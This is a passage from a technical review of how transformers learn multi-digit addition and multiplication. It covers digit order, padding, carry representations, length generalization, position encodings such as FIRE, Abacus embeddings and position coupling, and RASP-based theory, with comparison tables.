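Satariyan and colleagues trained the version without spaces only once. The gap is much wider than the differences among the three runs with spaces, but one run can't show how often the compact format fails. Other models have learned many products with the digits in ordinary order and without such spaces. Shen and colleagues' padded model got 73% of four-digit products right, and Qiu and colleagues' eight-layer model got 64.9% of five-digit ones. Shen and colleagues did type a space before every digit, but only to make each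 digit a single token, so the spaces gave the model no free position. Separators therefore seem to make up for something in Satariyan and colleagues' set-up, but they aren't necessary for multiplication in general.

A plausible reason is that the model can use the space before an answer digit to predict that digit. In compact format, it must make this prediction at the previous digit's position, which also has to represent the previous digit. The model can also store intermediate results at the spaces, and the spaces may make columns easier to align. Satariyan and colleagues propose separating these explanations by putting spaces only in the question or only in the answer, or by using a different filler token.

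The training data may also have helped. Satariyan and colleagues balanced it to include plenty of products for every possible number of carries, from zero to seven. But the compact model trained on the same mix, so balancing wasn't enough without the spaces.

In the successful model, the internal states at the spaces form the carry ring described earlier, in which the angle corresponds to the incoming carry. When Satariyan and colleagues examined products without any carries, the states covered only a short arc, while products with a carry into all seven possible columns filled almost the whole ring. The model uses the same code in both cases, but products with many carries include more different carry values. The units and tens form only arcs because they have fewer different carry values.

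The patching results fit the structure of multiplication. The carry into column 1 comes from a single partial product, and column 7 has no partial products of its own, so its digit is just the carry. For both columns, the effect of copying the state at the preceding space levelled off by the second layer in all three runs. For columns 2 to 6, whose carries depend on several lower columns, the effect rose only in later layers.

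These results depend on pairing questions with the same or nearly the same column sum. When Satariyan and colleagues copied an average state from questions with different column sums, the digit followed the new carry only about 10% of the time. But because the sums are matched, the test can't show whether the state holds only the carry or the running value. Pairs whose column sums end in different digits could show this. Suppose one question has a column sum of 120 and a carry of 10, and the copied state comes from a question with a sum of 123 and a carry of 5. If the state holds only the carry, the new total is 120 + 5 = 125 and the digit becomes 5. If it holds the running value, the total is 123 + 5 = 128 and the digit becomes 8.

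### Comparing the recipes

The table shows results without written steps or an auxiliary loss:

| Study | Digits | Format | Layers | Training data | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | 4 × 4 | Units first | 2 or 12 | 80,800 products | about 1% |
| Qiu and colleagues (2024) | 5 × 5 | Units first | more than 1 | Random digits | 8.7% |
| Qiu and colleagues (2024) | 5 × 5 | Units first | 12 | More easy examples | 99.9% |
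| Shen and colleagues | 5 × 5 | Units first, no padding | 12 | 300,000, mixed lengths | 2% |
| Shen and colleagues | 5 × 5 | Highest digit first, padded | 12 | 300,000, mixed lengths | 59% |
| Shen and colleagues | 5 × 5 | Units first, padded | 12 | 300,000, mixed lengths | 100% |
| Satariyan and colleagues | 4 × 4 | Highest digit first, padded, no spaces | 6 | 1 million, balanced by carries | 1% |
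| Satariyan and colleagues | 4 × 4 | Highest digit first, padded, spaces | 6 | 1 million, balanced by carries | 78–89% |

Transformers can therefore learn to multiply numbers of these lengths, even though ordinary training fails. The two setups that reached almost 100% have the same main features: several layers, digits written units first, a fixed position for every column, and many training examples in which a factor has only one nonzero digit. Bai and colleagues' 12-layer model had the first three, but it trained on a small set of four-digit factors. A lack of easy examples may explain why it failed, though they didn't test this.

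We can't tell from the table how much each ingredient contributes, because the models also differ in size and training time. Shen and colleagues' model processed 90 million examples, counting repeats. Qiu and colleagues describe training on 2,000 batches of 64, or 128,000 examples. That would be remarkably few for 99.9% accuracy, and the figure may apply only to their one-layer models. Ordinary order remains harder, since no model in the table that wrote the highest digit first got more than 90% of products right.

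### Does the layout create the difficulty?

Wei attributes long-range dependencies to the layout, not to multiplication itself. He calls such a dependency a "mirage" if it disappears under another combination of layout and architecture that also allows a simpler rule and works on longer numbers. His example is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all update by the same rule, using only their neighbours.

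The grid starts with every partial product of two binary numbers. At each step, the values outside the first column move diagonally towards it, which brings products of the same place value together. In the first column, each cell keeps the remainder after division by 2 and passes the rest to the next place as a carry. For 3 × 3, or 11 × 11 in binary, the first column changes like this:

| Step | Ones | Twos | Fours | Eights |
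|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The result is 1001, or 9 in decimal. After learning this update from numbers of two to six bits, Wei's 321-parameter network multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits, whose products have up to 2,467 decimal digits. It made no errors in testing, which used 50 pairs for each length tested above 16 bits.

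This shows that multiplication can consist entirely of local steps, but the network had much less to learn than a transformer that reads two rows of digits. It was given the partial products, the correct result of each step during training, and a signal for whether each value was odd or even. A rounding operation also removed small errors before they could build up. The network only had to learn to move values, add them and pass on carries. Wei's experiments also cover only binary numbers, although he expects decimal multiplication to stay local with a more elaborate encoding.

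High digits still depend on low ones in the grid, but the dependence is spread over time. A carry moves one cell per step, and multiplying two 4,096-bit numbers takes 4,106 steps. Writing the units first similarly lets a transformer work in steps, because it can use the digits it has already written. Padding helps with the layout, the other half of Wei's argument, by putting each column in a fixed place.

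Wei accepts that transformers can learn multiplication at a fixed length, but objects that methods like Qiu and colleagues' don't work on longer numbers. His own transformers had the same weakness on the grid. He attributes it partly to attention weights always adding up to 1, so a larger grid spreads the same total over more cells than the model saw in training.

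## Why do models trained on short numbers fail on longer ones?

Wei's transformers failed on numbers longer than those in their training data, as did the reversed-order adders trained by Lee and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues. Researchers call success on longer inputs length generalization. The architecture doesn't rule it out, because a transformer applies the same weights at every position and the rule for adding a column is the same in the units as in the millions. But the model has to find a column's two digits before it can add them, and how it finds them depends on how it represents position.

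### Absolute, relative and absent positions

If we number the tokens in 47+38=85 from the left, the tens digits, 4 and 3, are at positions 1 and 4, the units digits are at positions 2 and 5, and "=" is at position 6. In 147+238=385, position 1 holds a hundreds digit and position 4 holds the plus sign.

Xu and colleagues used an absolute encoding, which adds a vector for each position to the embedding of the token there. In the usual version, which *Position Coupling* (2024) describes, the tokens get consecutive position numbers and the model learns one vector for each. A head can then learn to read positions 1 and 4 for the tens digit, which works only for two-digit sums. Longer sums also include positions that never occurred in training, whose vectors still have their random starting values. An older variant calculates a vector for every position from sines and cosines, but the model hasn't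 learned what to do with the new ones.

With a relative encoding, attention depends on the distance between two tokens. At the "=" in 47+38=85, the model needs the tens digits, which are 5 and 2 tokens back. After it writes the 8, it needs the units digits, which are also 5 and 2 tokens back, so one rule works for both columns. In 147+238=385, the distances are 7 and 3. For two n-digit numbers with an n-digit sum, they are 2n + 1 and n, which are the same for every column but grow with the length of the numbers.

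A decoder-only transformer can also do without a position encoding, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi et al., 2023) proves that the first layer can compute each token's position. If a head attends equally to every token so far, and the start token contributes 1 and the others 0, the head's output at the tenth token is 1/10, which the MLP can convert to 10. From the second layer on, heads can compare these numbers to attend by distance.

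### Training on five digits, testing on twenty

Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, compared absolute and relative encodings on addition. Like Kruthoff's three-digit adders, their models are encoders, which output all the answer digits at once. The researchers trained them on numbers of up to five digits and tested them on sums of 6 to 20 digits. All of them got 100% on the trained lengths. The table gives the percentage of longer sums they got right, averaged over three runs:

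| Encoding | Model | 6 digits | 10 digits | 15 digits | 20 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Best of four | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative | 6 layers | 100 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 21.3 |
| Relative | 10 layers | 98.9 | 74.6 | 47.3 | 0.4 |
| Relative | 6 layers, shared weights | 92.1 | 70.6 | 31.2 | 0.1 |
| Relative | 10 layers, shared weights | 100 | 99.9 | 98.3 | 18.2 |

The best results, 98.3% at 15 digits and 21.3% at 20, come from two different models. Results also vary widely between relative encodings. With another variant, one model fell to 22.5% at 10 digits and 0% at 15.

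Padding probably helped the models with relative position embeddings a great deal. Jelassi and colleagues padded both numbers on the right to the longest length they would test, during training as well as testing. When the two numbers have the same number of digits, digits in the same column are therefore always the same distance apart, which largely removes the problem of distances growing with length.

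Padding didn't help models with absolute position encodings handle longer numbers. An absolute encoding adds the position's vector to the digit's vector, so a 7 in the second place and a 7 in the sixth are different inputs to the network. Training on five-digit numbers adjusts the network's response to a 7 in the second place but not to one in the sixth, because the sixth place held only padding.

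Jelassi and colleagues tested whether carries were the obstacle by training models on addition without carries, in which 99 and 35 give 24. The absolute model's accuracy again fell from 100% at five digits to 5.3% at six and 0% at ten, while the relative model still got 78% right at 20 digits. On the longer sums, the absolute model nearly always got the five leftmost digits right, the places where it had seen digits in training, and failed on the rest. During training on ordinary addition, an absolute model seemed to learn each answer digit independently, while a relative model learned all but the first and last together.

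Addition modulo 100 complicates this account. The answer has only two digits, and a model that used absolute position embeddings and was trained on five-digit numbers answered 73.3% of ten-digit problems correctly. Because the padding is on the right, the last two digits of a ten-digit number occupy positions where the model had seen only padding, yet it often used them correctly. Jelassi and colleagues conclude that the changing length of the answer is an important part of the problem.

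They also found that when a relative model got 20-digit sums wrong, most of its answers had only a few wrong digits, usually the highest one or two. Almost all the errors occurred in sums with at least three carries, two of them in a row, but nearly every random 20-digit sum has that many, so this is weak evidence that carries cause the errors.

### Is no encoding better than any?

Kazemnejad and colleagues trained decoder-only models with about 107 million parameters on ten tasks, including addition, copying and sorting. For most tasks the training examples had lengths of up to 20 and the test examples up to 40. The researchers ranked five ways of handling position by accuracy on the longer inputs:

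| Encoding | How it works | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | Order enters only because tokens can't read ahead | Best |
| T5's relative bias | Adds a learned number for each distance to the attention score, with one shared number for all large distances | Close second |
| ALiBi | Subtracts a penalty that grows with distance | Middle |
| Rotary | Rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to position | Poor |
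| Absolute | Adds a vector of sines and cosines | Poor |

Rotary encoding makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, but on longer inputs it behaved more like the absolute encoding. Models without a position encoding developed attention patterns most like those of models with T5's relative bias, so they seem to have learned something like relative positions during training. When the models wrote out intermediate steps, they did better on longer sums with every encoding, but addition was the only task where this happened.

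A model without position encoding may rank well on average over ten tasks and still be unable to add long numbers. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports that language models without position encoding also get worse beyond their training length, though less so than models with rotary encoding.

### The same sums in a wider layout

The absolute models above had to handle new positions and larger numbers at once. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) separated the two. Shintani trained a tiny decoder-only model, with one layer, four heads and vectors of 16 numbers, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written like 49+07=056. These sums contain all 200 digit rules that addition needs, one for each pair of digits with and without an incoming carry.

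He then wrote the same sums with an extra zero, as in 049+007=0056. Exact match fell from 0.92 to 0.0008. No number had changed, but the third character was now a digit instead of the plus sign, "=" had moved from sixth to eighth place, and the last three characters stood at positions the model had never used. (Since the training set contains every pair, the 0.92 means that the model got 8% of its own training sums wrong.)

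Shintani compared six versions of the model, each with five random seeds:

| Version | Two-digit layout | Same sums, three-digit layout |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions | 0.920 | 0.0008 |
| Absolute, trained on both layouts | 0.589 | 0.443 |
| Digits of a column share a position | 0.799 | 0 |
| Digit-aware positions | 0.429 | 0.0002 |
| Symmetry-aware positions | 0.748 | 0 |
| No positions | 0.094 | 0.0006 |

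Only training on both layouts helped much, and even that success is weak because the 0.443 is again accuracy on training sums. The three specially designed encodings are simplified versions of published ones, including position coupling and Abacus embeddings, so their failure here isn't evidence against the originals. The construction of Kazemnejad and colleagues recovers positions in the first layer for use from the second. This model has only one layer, so that construction would lead us to expect its poor result without position encodings.

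### What goes wrong after the layout

Shintani next took models trained on both layouts and added training examples to correct one type of error at a time. These examples presumably include real three-digit sums, since the model could hardly learn about hundreds digits otherwise. The later stages therefore show which errors remain after the model has seen some longer numbers, and no longer test how well it extends a rule by itself.

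The next error was in the hundreds digit. In the sum of two numbers below 100, this digit is always 0 or 1 and equals the carry out of the tens. The model had learned to write that carry as the hundreds digit. For 201+760=0961, where the tens don't carry, this rule gives 0 instead of 9. At the hundreds digit, the model scored the carry value far above the correct digit. Training on examples aimed at this mistake raised the correct digit's score above the carry value's, while the same amount of extra training on familiar sums did not.

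After this correction, the model got the top two digits right in 69% of sums without a carry into the hundreds, up from almost none. But when the top two digits were right, the lower two were both right only 5% of the time, and exact-match accuracy was just 3%.

Joining the upper digits to the lower ones was thus the third difficulty. Starting from a model with the hundreds error corrected, Shintani compared four sets of extra examples of equal size. The results for sums with a carry into the hundreds were:

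| Extra examples | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Control | 0.416 |
| Upper digits only | 0.414 |
| Lower digits only | 0.512 |
| Lower digits together with the correct upper digits | 0.700 |

The last set also did best on the two other kinds of three-digit sum, and again in a two-layer model with vectors twice as long. When that model got the top two digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was the only error 95% to 97% of the time.

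These tens errors form the fourth stage. In a study with ten seeds, the tens digit was on average too low when the tens column sent no carry and too high when it did. Examples aimed at this pattern raised exact match on sums of 1000 or more from 0.664 to 0.822. Shintani interprets the pattern as a specific error tied to the carry, but much cruder mistakes would produce a similar one. In random sums, ignoring incoming carries, the correct tens digit averages 6 when the column doesn't carry and about 2.7 when it does. A model that output a random tens digit regardless of the carry would therefore also be too low on average in the first case and too high in the second.

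The experiment shows clearly that a model can know every digit rule and still fail on longer numbers. It is less certain that the four stages apply elsewhere, because Shintani studied very small models in one format, inferred their rules from answers, scores and attention without tracing the circuits, and repaired the errors in an order he chose.

### Which tasks should extend to longer inputs?

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues looked for a general rule that separates tasks that extend to longer inputs from tasks that don't. They used RASP, a programming language whose instructions correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. RASP programs have no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. The researchers restricted the language further, to a version called RASP-L, in which a program may compare two positions or move to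 a neighbouring one, but may not perform calculations on positions, such as halving one.

According to their conjecture, a transformer trained until it masters the trained lengths is likely to extend to longer ones if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program describes how.
3. The training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the trained lengths.

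Ordinary addition does badly on the second condition for two reasons. The carry moves from right to left while the model writes from left to right, and finding the digits of a column requires arithmetic on positions, such as locating the middle of the question. Reversing the answer solves only the carry problem. To make digits easier to find, Zhou and colleagues added index hints, which are letters that mark the columns, so that 54+37 becomes a5b4+a3b7 and the model can find a digit by its letter.

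They tested the hinted versions on ordinary random sums and on sums with the longest possible carry chain, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. Together with earlier results on reversed addition without hints, the predictions compare with experiments as follows:

| Format | RASP-L program | Results on longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest digit first, no hints | No simple one found | No better than chance from 5 extra tokens on |
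| Units first, no hints | Still needs calculation with positions | Failure in the models of Lee and colleagues and of Xu and colleagues |
| Highest digit first, hints | Long | Success on random sums, failure on the longest carry chains |
| Units first, hints | Short | Success on both |

With the reversed format and hints, most runs added 50-digit numbers with the longest chains perfectly once training included numbers longer than about 40 digits. That is an increase in length of at most a quarter, much less than the increase from 5 to 15 digits in Jelassi and colleagues' best models.

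Meeting the third condition also helped. When Zhou and colleagues chose training sums to make carry chains of every length equally common, the models that write the highest digit first also generalized to the longest chains. With ordinary random sums, a shorter program that ignores long chains fits the training data almost perfectly, much as the one-layer circuit of Quirke and Barez does.

In these experiments, the researchers shifted the training examples to random places in the model's input so that it learned every position vector. The model still failed at plain addition on longer numbers, so untrained position vectors can't be the whole explanation.

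Zhou and colleagues make their claim about models that read and write from left to right. Jelassi and colleagues' models with relative position embeddings don't contradict it, even though they extended to longer numbers in ordinary order and without hints. These models were encoders, which can read the whole question at every position, and the padding kept the digits of each column a constant distance apart.

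Zhou and colleagues present the rule as a description of what happens in training and don't claim that trained weights resemble a RASP-L program. Failing to find a short RASP-L program also doesn't prove that none exists. Nobody could settle that question, because the language lacks a complete formal definition, as Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*.

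### What is proved

Huang and colleagues replaced the conjecture with a theorem about an idealised form of training. For each maximum length n, the learner picks a transformer that is correct on every input up to length n/2 and has nearly the lowest complexity of all such transformers. The complexity measure includes the number of layers and heads, the size of the weights, and the amount of attention between distant positions. The theorem applies if a single idealised transformer can do the task at all lengths while using position only to attend within a fixed distance or to follow a repeating pattern, such as every third token. In that case, once n is large enough, every transformer the learner picks is correct on all inputs up to length n.

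Many such tasks can be written in C-RASP, a formally defined relative of RASP-L whose programs count the earlier positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The models succeeded on the tasks that have a C-RASP program and failed on those the researchers had proved to have none.

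Addition of n-digit numbers falls outside the guarantee, and Huang and colleagues prove this by counting information. Adding 000 to 583 means copying 583, so a model that adds must be able to copy any number. If the text of such a sum is split in half, the first half contains the number and the second half contains the answer. A transformer that uses position only in the two permitted ways can pass limited information from the first half to the second, and that limit grows by only a fixed number of bits each time the length doubles. Copying needs more than three bits for every digit, so for long enough numbers the transformer can't pass enough information to copy them.

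In plain addition, the two digits to be added are 2n + 1 and n positions back, so a head that attends only within a fixed distance can't reach them in long sums. Reversing the answer doesn't help, because the model still has to move digits from one side of the equation to the other.

The theorem shows that, under the idealised training, some part of the complexity must keep growing with the length. This doesn't rule out a transformer that can add longer numbers than it saw in training. The theorem also assumes a fixed vocabulary, so it doesn't directly cover addition with index hints at unlimited length, which needs a new letter for every further column. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a later version of the framework, C\*-RASP, in which the vocabulary may grow as well. For hinted addition, the evidence discussed here remains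 the experiments and the conjecture of Zhou and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues don't say how long the training inputs must be for the guarantee to hold. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that for C-RASP programs with two or more layers, no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program. Their proof works because such programs can express equations to be solved in whole numbers, and no general method can determine whether these equations have a solution. Two programs may therefore agree on every short input and differ only on an input whose length can't be predicted.

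For transformers that calculate with a fixed number of digits, as real hardware does, there is a training length that guarantees correct answers on longer inputs. Yang and colleagues prove that this length grows exponentially with the size of the program, and that in the worst case no shorter length is enough. The guarantee also assumes that the learner sees every possible input up to that length and fits all of them perfectly.

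These are worst cases, and trained models often need far less. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) still describes C-RASP as the most predictive account available, but lists open problems with it and proposes a more precise analysis. None of the 2026 bounds gives a training length for plain addition, because they apply only to tasks that C-RASP can express.

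## Which position encodings extend addition to longer numbers?

With ordinary position encodings, the places of a column's digits change with the length of the numbers. Three schemes avoid this by giving digits of the same decimal place a shared label: index hints, Abacus embeddings and position coupling. Under each of them, 653 + 49 = 702 looks like this:

| Scheme | Text of the sum | Labels |
|---|---|---|
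| Index hints | a3b5c6d0+a9b4c0d0=a2b0c7d0 | The letters in the text |
| Abacus embeddings | 356+94=207 | 1 2 3 0 1 2 0 1 2 3 |
| Position coupling | 653+049=2070 | 6 7 8 9 6 7 8 9 8 7 6 5 |

The units digits 3, 9 and 2 share the letter a in the first row, the number 1 in the second and the number 8 in the third. The first two rows reverse all three numbers, and the third reverses only the answer. The extra zeros make both addends the same length and leave room for a final carry.

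### Index hints with a better relative encoding

*Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) reports that Zhou, Bradley and colleagues used index hints to extend addition from 30 digits to 45. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou, Alon and colleagues extended it from 40 digits to 100.

To write the tens digit of 702, a model with hints first writes the letter b. An attention head can then find the earlier b's and read the digits that follow them, 5 and 4. This takes two steps, because the model must first combine each digit with information about the letter in front of it. *Position Coupling* reports that one-layer models trained with hints got almost none of their training sums right.

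Zhou, Alon and colleagues combined the hints with reversed digits and two changes to the position encoding:

- **FIRE** is a relative encoding that adds a learned amount to each attention score. A small network computes this amount from log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c × max(L, i) + 1), where i is the position that reads, j is the position it reads from, and training sets c and L. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so a longer input never gives the network a value outside that range.
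- **Randomized positions** replace 1, 2, 3 with increasing numbers drawn at random from a range larger than any test needs, such as 4, 9, 11. The model then can't rely on the exact distances in short sums.

Their model has six layers and 25 million parameters, and trained on 30 million sums. In the best of ten runs, it got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right, at 2.5 times the training length. Jelassi and colleagues' encoders had extended addition threefold, but only from 5 digits to 15.

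Zhou, Alon and colleagues also tested what each ingredient contributes and found that its value depends on the others. Without hints, no encoding worked on longer numbers, and models with FIRE or with no position encoding did poorly even on 40-digit sums, a length they had trained on. Models trained on 10 digits without hints often added digits next to the correct ones when adding 11-digit numbers. Every encoding did worse with ordinary digit order than with reversed order. FIRE did best with ordinary order, but its accuracy fell beyond 60 digits. Randomized positions helped FIRE a great deal but harmed another relative encoding.

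Training on longer numbers helped more than proportionally. Models trained on up to 10 digits didn't extend to longer numbers at all, while training on up to 20 digits was enough to add 25-digit numbers, 30 was enough for 45, and 40 was enough for 100. Adding parameters didn't reliably help. A model with 5 million parameters got 80% of 100-digit sums right, more than one with 268 million.

### The effect of the random seed

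The 98% figure comes from a lucky run. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained ten models on the same data in the same order, with different starting weights. All ten reached near-zero training loss and perfect accuracy on the trained lengths, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes these results as ranging from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0% at 90 digits.

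The order of the training data also matters. Zhou, Alon and colleagues trained models from three sets of starting weights, each with five data orders. Accuracy varied even between models with the same starting weights, although some starting weights did well in almost any order. Stronger weight decay, which keeps the weights small, improved the odds only slightly. Training loss and performance on sums of trained length didn't predict which models would succeed on longer sums.

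Carries don't seem to cause the failures, since errors were about equally common with and without a carry. Apart from two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, and those errors followed no clear pattern.

### Abacus embeddings

Abacus embeddings put the label for each digit's place in the position encoding instead of the text. McLeish and colleagues give each digit a learned vector for its place within its own number, and they reverse the numbers so that the units digit always comes first.

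In training, the count starts at a random number from 1 to 100, the same for every number in a batch. If it starts at 58, the digits of 356 get the labels 58, 59 and 60. If the numbers have up to 20 digits, their sums have up to 21, so training covers the vectors for labels 1 to 120. In testing, the count starts at 1, so a 100-digit sum uses only labels that appeared in training.

The random start also teaches the model a symmetry of addition, that shifting all the labels by the same amount must not change the answer. Seeing similar sums under many different labels makes the model less likely to learn a separate rule for each label.

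The range of starting numbers strictly limits how long a sum the model can compute. For 120-digit sums, McLeish and colleagues raised the highest starting number to 101, which is just enough for the 121 digits such a sum can have. With higher starting numbers, they extended addition from 30 digits to up to 204, a factor of 6.8. The models performed poorly on the highest labels, which few training examples reach.

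McLeish and colleagues compared several designs, each of which passes the input through 16 layers. They trained on 20 million sums of numbers with up to 20 digits, for one day on a single graphics processor. They then tested every pair of lengths up to 100 digits in which at least one number was longer than 20, and averaged over three runs:

- A standard transformer got 92.9% of these sums right.
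- Input injection adds the embedded question again at every layer, so that later layers can still read the original digits. It cut the errors by half.
- A looped transformer with input injection runs a block of eight layers twice with the same weights. It got 99.1% right with about half as many parameters, 64 million instead of 122 million.

McLeish and colleagues say that looping halved the errors that remained after input injection. If input injection and looping had each halved the errors, the error rate would have fallen from 7.1% to about 1.8%. It fell to 0.9%, so at least one of them must have cut errors by more than half.

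Looping also helps without Abacus embeddings. Among models trained on up to 40 digits with FIRE or no position encoding, looped models did best on longer numbers, with about a tenth of the parameters. At 120 digits, five looped models with Abacus embeddings each got at least 95% of sums right, so their accuracy depends much less on the random seed than that of models with hints.

### Position coupling

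A team at the Korean university KAIST and Google Research independently developed position coupling, which is almost the same method as Abacus embeddings, at about the same time. Both methods start numbering positions from a random number in training, but position coupling pads the numbers with zeros and leaves the question in ordinary order.

Both methods use less computation and memory than index hints. Hints double the number of tokens, which can quadruple training time and memory, and the model has to write the letters as well as the digits.

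Most of the team's addition models have one layer with four attention heads. The team counted a length as solved if the median accuracy, usually over eight runs, was above 95%. Models trained on up to 10 digits solved sums of up to 70 digits, and those trained on up to 20 digits solved sums of up to 135. Models trained on up to 30 digits solved sums of up to 200, the longest in that test. In a separate experiment, training on up to 160 digits was enough to solve sums of up to 500.

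For the tests up to 200 digits, the team kept the version of each model that had the lowest loss on 200-digit sums. The models never trained on those sums, but the sums influenced which weights the team tested. Someone with only short sums couldn't choose this way and might get a worse model.

Models with one to five layers performed about equally well. Those with six were slightly worse, though their best runs were almost perfect at 200 digits. The team suspects that deeper models more easily learn shortcuts that work only on the trained lengths. A single layer did need padding and a reversed answer. With the answer in ordinary order, it made some errors even on trained lengths, which fits Quirke and Barez's finding that one layer can't resolve long carry chains when it writes the highest digit first. Without padding or reversal, six layers did better than one.

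Absolute positions with random starting numbers but no shared labels failed on longer sums, as they had for Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, so the shared labels must have enabled the models to add longer numbers. With the team's own version of index hints, six-layer models trained on 30 digits reached about 50 digits and failed completely at 70. That version didn't use FIRE, so it doesn't test the full method of Zhou, Alon and colleagues.

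### Why one layer can be enough

The KAIST team worked out weights by hand to prove that a transformer with one layer and two heads can add very long numbers. Suppose the model is completing 653+049=2070, with the answer's digits in reverse order, and has written 2 and 0. It has to write the hundreds digit next, and the 0 it has just written has the label 7.

1. The first head looks for digits with the next lower label, 6. It finds 6 and 0 in the question, which add up to 6.
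2. The second head looks for digits with the label 7. It finds 5 and 4 in the question and the 0 just written.
3. The MLP subtracts the written digit from the two question digits: 5 + 4 − 0 = 9. A result of 9 or 10 means that the tens column produced a carry, and −1 or 0 means that it didn't.
4. The MLP adds the carry to the first head's sum, and the model writes 6 + 1 = 7.

This is the carry check that reversed order allows, so long carry chains make no difference.

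To find matching labels, the heads compare codes. Each label gets a code of P plus or minus signs, which amounts to writing it in binary. Multiplying two codes sign by sign and adding up the results gives P if they are the same and at most P − 2 if they differ. The head magnifies this gap until nearly all its attention falls on the matches. P signs can encode 2^P labels, so one more sign doubles the length the model can handle. Each token stores its own code and that of the next label, and the rest of the calculation needs 17 more entries. An embedding with d entries is therefore enough for numbers of up to

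2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With d = 41, that is 4,094 digits.

The proof does not give a single set of weights that adds numbers of every length, because longer sums need a larger embedding and stronger magnification to make the matching digits stand out from more tokens. It also does not show whether training finds such weights. To test this, the team trained a one-layer, two-head model on sums of up to five digits and examined its attention on six-digit sums. One head mostly read the two digits of the next column, and the other read the three digits of the column just answered, as in the proof. This shows that the model reads the right digits, but not that it combines them as the proof does.

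A one-layer transformer without position information can't add reliably. A head at "=" takes a weighted average in which each token's weight depends only on what the token is, so the order of the tokens makes no difference. For example, 12+34= and 13+24= contain the same tokens, so the model must begin both answers with the same digit, but the correct answers, 46 and 37, differ in both digits. The KAIST team calculated that such a model can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums right, 1% of four-digit sums and 0.13% of five-digit sums. Reversed order and index hints can't raise these limits, which apply only to single-layer models.

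### Adding many numbers

With two numbers, a head has to find two digits per column. With thirty numbers it would have to find thirty, and a model trained on at most ten has never done that. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, a later paper from the same group, avoid the problem by having the model write out running totals. For 57 + 48 + 96, the sequence is:

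057+048+096=000>750>501>102

The reversed totals are 0, 57, 105 and 201. Each step adds one number from the question to the previous total, so the model always needs the same few digits. Every token now has two labels, one for its decimal place and one that shows which number in the question belongs to which total.

Cho and colleagues trained on sums of two to ten numbers with up to ten digits each, and tested on sums of up to thirty numbers with up to thirty digits each. Their six-layer model had a median accuracy of at least 67.8% for every combination of number count and digit length. A much smaller model, with two layers and two heads per layer, reached at least 90.0%. An answer to the largest problems, including the running totals, is 1,023 tokens long and every token must be correct, so 90% accuracy on them means about one wrong token in 10,000.

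The models needed both the shared labels and the running totals. Without the running totals, their accuracy outside the trained range was close to zero. When FIRE or no position encoding replaced the shared labels, they failed completely at adding thirteen numbers of thirteen digits each.

### Multiplication within and beyond the trained length

Shared labels help less in multiplication than in addition. All the digits in a column of a sum have the same label, but a column of a product combines pairs of digits with different labels, such as a₀b₃ and a₁b₂ in column 3. Longer factors add more such pairs.

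If one factor always has two digits, each column has at most two partial products, and position coupling works without written steps. The KAIST team trained models on first factors of up to 40 digits, and these models generalized to at least 90 digits. Models with one layer failed even on the training products, while two or more layers were enough. The team also proved that a two-layer model with ten heads in total can multiply a very long number by a two-digit one.

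Models that multiply two long factors have mostly succeeded only within the range of lengths they were trained on. McLeish and colleagues trained looped transformers with Abacus embeddings on factors of up to 15 digits. These models got nearly all products right within that range but did poorly on longer factors. They used no padding, unlike Shen and colleagues' model, which was less accurate.

Cho and colleagues extended multiplication to longer numbers in both factors by having the model write out long multiplication. For 37 × 925, it first writes the products 185, 74 and 333, then adds them up in running totals, moving each one a place further to the left. Three sets of labels show which digits belong together at each stage. After training on factors of up to 10 digits, the models multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits by numbers of up to 15 with a median accuracy of at least 78.55%. Without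 written steps, none of their models learned even the products in the trained range, whatever the encoding. McLeish and colleagues' models did learn such products, so this isn't a general limit. Those models used more computation per token and a different training method.

### How the results compare

The table lists the longest problems on which each method still did well:

| Task and method | Trained on up to | Tested on | Exact match | Scoring |
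|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, hints with FIRE | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% | Best of 10 runs |
| Addition, Abacus, standard | 20 digits | Up to 100 digits | 92.9% | Mean of 3 runs and all longer length pairs |
| Addition, Abacus, looped | 20 digits | Up to 100 digits | 99.1% | Mean of 3 runs and all longer length pairs |
| Addition, Abacus, looped | 20 digits | 120 digits | 95% or more | 5 runs, equal lengths |
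| Addition, coupling | 10 digits | 70 digits | over 95% | Median of 8 runs |
| Addition, coupling | 20 digits | 135 digits | over 95% | Median of 8 runs |
| Addition, coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits | over 95% | Median of 8 runs |
| Addition, coupling | 160 digits | 500 digits | over 95% | Median |
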